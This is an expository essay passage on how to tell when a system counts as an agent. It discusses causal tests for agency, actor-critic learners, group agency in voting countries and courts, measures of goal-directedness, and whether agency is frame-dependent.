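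However, designers who knew about the altered heater would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They treat most programs that learn by trial and error the same way. The training process adapts to a new environment, but the finished program usually doesn't, because its rule is fixed. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

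Sapolsky would say the same of people. But a man who switches to tea after finding that evening coffee keeps him awake has adapted his own rule, so he passes the test without help from his upbringing or ancestors. In a blog post on agency and causation, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat such differences as matters of degree. A person who notices the cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to evolve warmer fur.

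### The actor and the critic

Many programs that learn by trial and error have two parts, called the actor and the critic. The program's designers define a reward, a number that measures how well things have gone. The critic predicts how much reward each action would bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest predicted reward.

Suppose a program of this kind sends a delivery van by the motorway or by a back road. The reward is 1 if the customer tips and 0 if not. The van arrives on time with probability 0.9 by the motorway and 0.5 by the back road, and the customer tips with probability 0.8 if it is on time and 0.2 if it is late. A well-trained critic would predict

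motorway: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

back road: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50

The actor therefore picks the motorway. If roadworks then reduce the motorway's chance of an on-time arrival to 0.3, the critic lowers its prediction for the motorway to 0.38 once it has learned about them, and the actor switches to the back road.

The program as a whole seems to pursue tips, but neither of its parts does. If we froze the critic's predictions at 0.74 and 0.50, the actor would keep sending the van into the roadworks. The critic only has to make its predictions match the rewards, and in a town where nobody tipped it would do this perfectly by predicting zero.

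This caused trouble for researchers who use causal graphs to work out what a system has an incentive to influence. Kenton and colleagues report that Paul Christiano questioned the method in 2019, because a reasonable-looking graph of an actor–critic program, with the critic as the only agent, implied that the program wasn't trying to influence the reward. Using their own tests, Kenton and colleagues find two agents, the actor and the critic. They also drew a simpler graph with a single agent that pursues the reward, and called it an accurate description of the same system, but didn't explain what makes it accurate.

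Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) provide the missing explanation in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They start with a detailed model, a coarser one, and a dictionary that translates some interventions on the detailed model into interventions on the coarser one. The coarser model is valid if it gives the same probabilities for the outcomes as the detailed model for every intervention in the dictionary. They also prefer every possible intervention on the coarser model to correspond to at least one on the detailed model.

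In the van example, the coarser model leaves out the critic and keeps the choice of road, the arrival and the tip. Let m and b be the chances of arriving on time by the motorway and the back road, and let t and u be the chances of a tip when the van is on time and when it is late. The program takes the motorway if

mt + (1 − m)u ≥ bt + (1 − b)u

This is the actor's rule with the critic's predictions written out in full. However we change the roads or the customers, the van goes the same way in both models. In the coarser model, the choice responds directly to the roads and the tips, and it always gives the best chance of a tip. So this model contains one agent, which maximises reward.

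Both descriptions are correct. We froze the critic's predictions and found that the actor wasn't trying to get tips, but we can't run that test in a model without a critic.

Someone might object that the single agent exists only because the dictionary leaves out awkward interventions. If a hacker set the critic's prediction for the motorway to zero, the program would take the back road however good the motorway was. The coarser model has no critic, so this case doesn't count against it, but the omission does limit what the model covers. We treat people in much the same way. A blow to the head can make a man act against all his aims, but we still use his aims to predict what he will do when he hasn't been hit.

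We have just written the program's laws without mentioning the critic, but the actor still needs the critic to find the better road. This is another reason to doubt Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi's argument that a higher-level function does nothing if we can eliminate it from a system's laws.

### Can agents appear from nowhere?

If leaving out details can turn two agents into one, perhaps it can also produce an agent where there were none. Jørgensen and colleagues prove a theorem about when this can't happen. Roughly, a thing in a valid coarser model is not an agent, except in a trivial sense, if two conditions hold:

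- None of the components that make it up ever changes its rule in response to changes in other mechanisms.
- The coarser model keeps every distinction among the thing's direct causes.

The first condition is unsurprising. Describing a wall of rocks as a dam doesn't make it an agent, because none of the rocks adapts to anything.

To understand the second, imagine a fan that runs whenever the temperature is above 25°. Its rule never changes. But suppose we describe the temperature more coarsely, recording only whether a day is "warm", meaning above 20°. In a mild climate, most warm days are about 22° and the fan rarely runs on them, while in a hot climate most are about 30° and it nearly always runs. What the fan does on a warm day now seems to depend on the climate, as though it had adapted. If we recorded the actual temperature, we would see that it follows the same rule in both climates.

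The laws that govern a mouse's atoms never change, but the reasoning behind the theorem doesn't exclude mice, because describing a mouse as having a rule that changes loses information about the causes of its choice. A mouse adapts by remembering earlier runs, and its memory is an arrangement of atoms. At the level of atoms, the memory is one more cause of where the mouse goes. The mouse seems to have a rule that changes only when we leave its memory out of the description.

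The trivial sense of "agent" comes from an old problem. If something scores zero whatever it does, then everything it does is the best it could do, so even a rock maximises this score. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore require an agent's behaviour to vary with its circumstances. This excludes the rock, but something whose behaviour varied pointlessly could still count as maximising a constant score. The theorem is also only a first step, because it gives conditions that rule out an agent at the higher level but none that guarantee one.

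### Five countries decide how much to pollute

Jørgensen and colleagues also wanted to know when a country behaves like a single agent. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, the smallest with 99 and the largest with 412. Each country votes on its level of pollution, q. If Q is the world total, each citizen's utility is

aq − bq² − dQ²

Here a measures how much a citizen gains from local pollution, b how quickly those gains run out, and d how much the world's pollution harms that citizen. These numbers differ from citizen to citizen.

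The researchers then reduced a by different amounts for different citizens, as a tax or an advertising campaign might, and calculated where pollution would settle once nobody could do better by changing their vote. They tried to predict the result from a coarser model without citizens, in which each country is one agent with a utility of the same form, Aq − Bq² − DQ². Such a country would choose

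q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q

so it would pollute less if the other countries polluted more. A neural network learned from 1,000 sets of changes how to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences. The researchers tested it on 500 new sets and compared its errors with those of a forecast that the changes would have no effect.

| How each country votes | Error with countries as agents | Error of the no-change forecast | Difference |
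|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting uses payments to ensure that voters can't gain by misreporting how much they value an outcome. Suppose three neighbours are deciding whether to install a street lamp. It is worth £30 to Ann, but the other two dislike it and would pay £10 and £15 to avoid it. Ann's £30 exceeds their combined £25, so they install it. Without Ann, the others would not have installed the lamp, so her vote costs them £25, and she pays that amount. She is still £5 better off. If the lamp were worth only £20 to her, she could get it by exaggerating, but she would still pay £25 and end up £5 worse off.

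In the simulation, this rule makes each country choose the pollution level that maximises its citizens' total utility, which has the same form as each citizen's utility. For example, if a country had two citizens whose values of a were 0.5 and 0.4, its A would be 0.9. So the one-agent model is exactly right here, and the remaining error must come from the neural network's estimates. This makes the 95 per cent less impressive, because the choice of equations guaranteed that an accurate model existed.

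Under median voting, each country adopts the median of its citizens' preferred levels. A single utility function predicts this level well, although that wasn't guaranteed. It probably works because the country behaves roughly like its middle voter, but a different citizen may be in the middle after preferences change.

When a randomly drawn citizen decides, every decision comes from somebody with clear aims, but those aims differ from one draw to the next. Under this rule, treating the country as an agent gave worse forecasts than assuming that nothing would change. Some of this failure may be due to luck. Even the no-change forecast did much worse than under the other rules, because nobody could predict which citizen would be drawn. A fairer test might compare the average result over many draws.

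Jørgensen and colleagues make clear that the simulation is a proof of concept with invented numbers. But the citizens and their preferences were the same under all three rules, so listing a country's components isn't enough to tell whether it acts as one agent. We also need to know how its citizens' votes combine.

A shared goal isn't enough to make two people one agent either. Suppose two friends have lost each other in a town and can't phone. Each can go to the station or the lake. Meeting at the station is worth 1 to each of them, meeting at the lake is worth 2, and not meeting is worth nothing. If each expects the other at the station, neither gains by going to the lake, so they may both end up at the station. A single agent choosing both destinations would always choose the lake. The friends would count as one agent if each imagined choosing first and assumed that the other would respond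 as well as possible. Kenton and colleagues' test treats all decisions with a shared goal as one agent's. They recognise this as a mistake in the case of a robot that helps a human and has the same goal.

### Three judges and a retrial

Philosophers usually argue for group agents in a different way. List and Pettit, in *Group agency and supervenience*, ask how a group's judgements depend on its members' judgements. A court case that Pettit discusses in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* shows why this question is hard. Three judges must decide whether to order a retrial. The law requires one if the original trial used inadmissible evidence or if the defendant was forced to confess.

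| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority rejects both possible grounds for a retrial and still votes to grant one. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox, and Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma.

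The court could avoid contradicting itself by voting only on the grounds and then applying the law. But it would refuse the retrial even though two of its three judges favour one. List and Pettit conclude that, in general, a rational group's judgement on a question has to depend on what its members think about a set of connected questions, not just that one.

Suppose Judge B agreed with Judge A about everything. The votes on the retrial itself would still be yes, yes and no. But a majority would now find that there had been inadmissible evidence, so a court that voted on the grounds would order the retrial. This court and the original one would reach opposite decisions, even though their judges hold the same opinions about the retrial.

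List and Pettit think a group can hold a view that most of its members reject, and that we then have to attribute the view to the group. They don't think this makes groups mysterious. The court's judgements still supervene on its members' contributions, if we consider their judgements on all the questions together.

Opponents of group agents can point out that the judges' opinions and the voting rule already explain everything the court does. They can add that judges may vote strategically. Judge A wants a retrial and knows that voting on the grounds will prevent it. If he pretends to think the confession was forced, a majority will appear to agree, and the court will order the retrial. The court's official view is then that the confession was forced, although only Judge B believes it. To understand how the court came to this view, we have to stop treating it as an agent and look at what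 Judge A wanted.

This objection is strong when members have a reason to lie, and it helps explain why voting rules matter so much. Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments remove that reason. But a single person can also be in conflict with himself. When someone talks himself into believing that one more cup of coffee will do no harm, we may explain the belief by his thirst, but we still think there is a person who holds it.

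The discursive dilemma is also less relevant to real groups than it might seem. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports an empirical test that found no break between the attitudes of groups and those of their members. It concludes that the theory of combining judgements is about how to design institutions, not whether group minds exist.

The simulated countries suggest a better reason for believing in group agents, which is that we can predict what a group does by treating it as one agent. Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting, a country's preferences are the sum of its citizens' preferences, so anyone who knew theirs could work out the country's, but we can still predict the country as one agent. A committee might often reach decisions that most of its members opposed, but so erratically that treating it as an agent would be useless. Disagreement with its members is therefore neither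 necessary nor sufficient for a group to be an agent in the sense that Jørgensen and colleagues use.

### The same mouse, drawn twice

All these results depend on which graph we draw. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that the 2022 test can give different answers about what is essentially the same model. In their version of the mouse example, the mouse can tell where the cheese is and moves towards or away from it. The test finds an agent only if we draw the network with mechanism variables. They complain that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism.

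Kenton and colleagues could reply that the two drawings describe different experiments. Only the drawing with mechanisms shows what the mouse would do if we changed its world and gave it time to learn. If we never run those experiments, we shouldn't expect to find the agent. This seems right, but then the test should return "don't know" for the second drawing, and it returns "no agent" instead.

MacDermott and colleagues propose measuring how well a goal predicts what something does. Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. We can score a forecast by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, so that scores closer to zero are better. A forecaster who assumes that the mouse wants the cheese but makes mistakes can do no better than to predict "towards" with probability 0.8, which scores

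0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

Tossing a coin scores ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and so would one that always ran away from it, because both behaviors are equally unlikely to be an accident. A mouse that wandered at random would score 0.

This measure doesn't need mechanism variables, and it comes in degrees, as Dennett would want. But it has its own problem with the choice of variables, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. A mouse that always turned left would count as maximally goal-directed towards turning left, while a mouse seeking warmth might score close to zero if we recorded only the cheese. The measure is also based only on what the mouse does in its usual surroundings, so if all the cheese is yellow, it can't distinguish a mouse seeking cheese from one seeking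 the colour yellow. To tell them apart, we would have to change the cheese, as Kenton and colleagues do.

### Does relative mean arbitrary?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (*Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, 2025) think no test could avoid this kind of dependence. They divide Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's three conditions into four (a boundary, being the source of one's actions, a goal, and adaptation) and argue that checking any of them requires making a choice first.

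For the boundary, they borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. When a person feels their way with a stick, we can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. For the source of action, they cite Kenton and colleagues, who admit that their verdicts depend on which variables are in the model. For goals, they describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°, which we could interpret as wanting that temperature. If a program always does the same thing in the same situation, we can call it adaptive because its actions vary with the situation, or fixed because its rule never changes.

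Abel and colleagues conclude that agency is always relative to a frame, and describe the choices that make up a frame as arbitrary. They offer no formal proof and leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest that we might prefer frames with more predictive or explanatory power. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then belong to the perspective rather than the system, and so would no longer be objective.

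Agency can be relative without being up to us, though both sides seem too quick to infer that it is up to us because it is relative. A passenger walking down a train may be moving at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the train and 105 relative to the track. We can choose which speed to ask about, but not what the answer is. Similarly, Jørgensen and colleagues chose to treat their countries as agents under all three voting rules, and under one of them the predictions were terrible. We are also free to interpret the broken thermostat as wanting 20°, but however we interpret it, it would not behave differently if its actions had different effects.

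Many apparent conflicts between frames disappear once we state the question in full. Kenton and colleagues describe a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer so that it will give correct readings. If the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the readings, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. If we leave out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if we leave out the readings instead, it becomes the goal. These verdicts are compatible because the designer chose the blueprint to get a certain thermometer, and wanted that thermometer to get correct readings.

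MacDermott and colleagues' blog post has a simpler example, in which Mr Jones waters his lawn with a sprinkler. If the sprinkler breaks, turning it on no longer affects the grass, so he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass. He can still walk round his garden, which that model leaves out. We can say all this without deciding whether he is really an agent.

Abel and colleagues have a stronger case about goals. Two goals may predict all of a creature's behavior equally well, including in every experiment we could run, and then the choice between them may be arbitrary. Dennett accepted this about beliefs and desires. But experiments rule out most goals, so not every choice of goal is arbitrary. For example, once we have seen the mouse on the ice learn to head left, we can no longer say that it only wants to head right.

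Even if we trust only the frame that includes everything, as the sceptic suggests, we can still derive the coarser model that includes the agent. In a description of every atom, the mouse's memory is one more variable and no rule ever changes, so Kenton and colleagues' test wouldn't find an agent. But anyone who had that description could work out what would happen if the cheese were usually on the left, and would find that the mouse learned to head left. Likewise, the detailed model of the van program doesn't mention the single agent that maximises tips, but the coarser model that does mention it follows from the detailed one.
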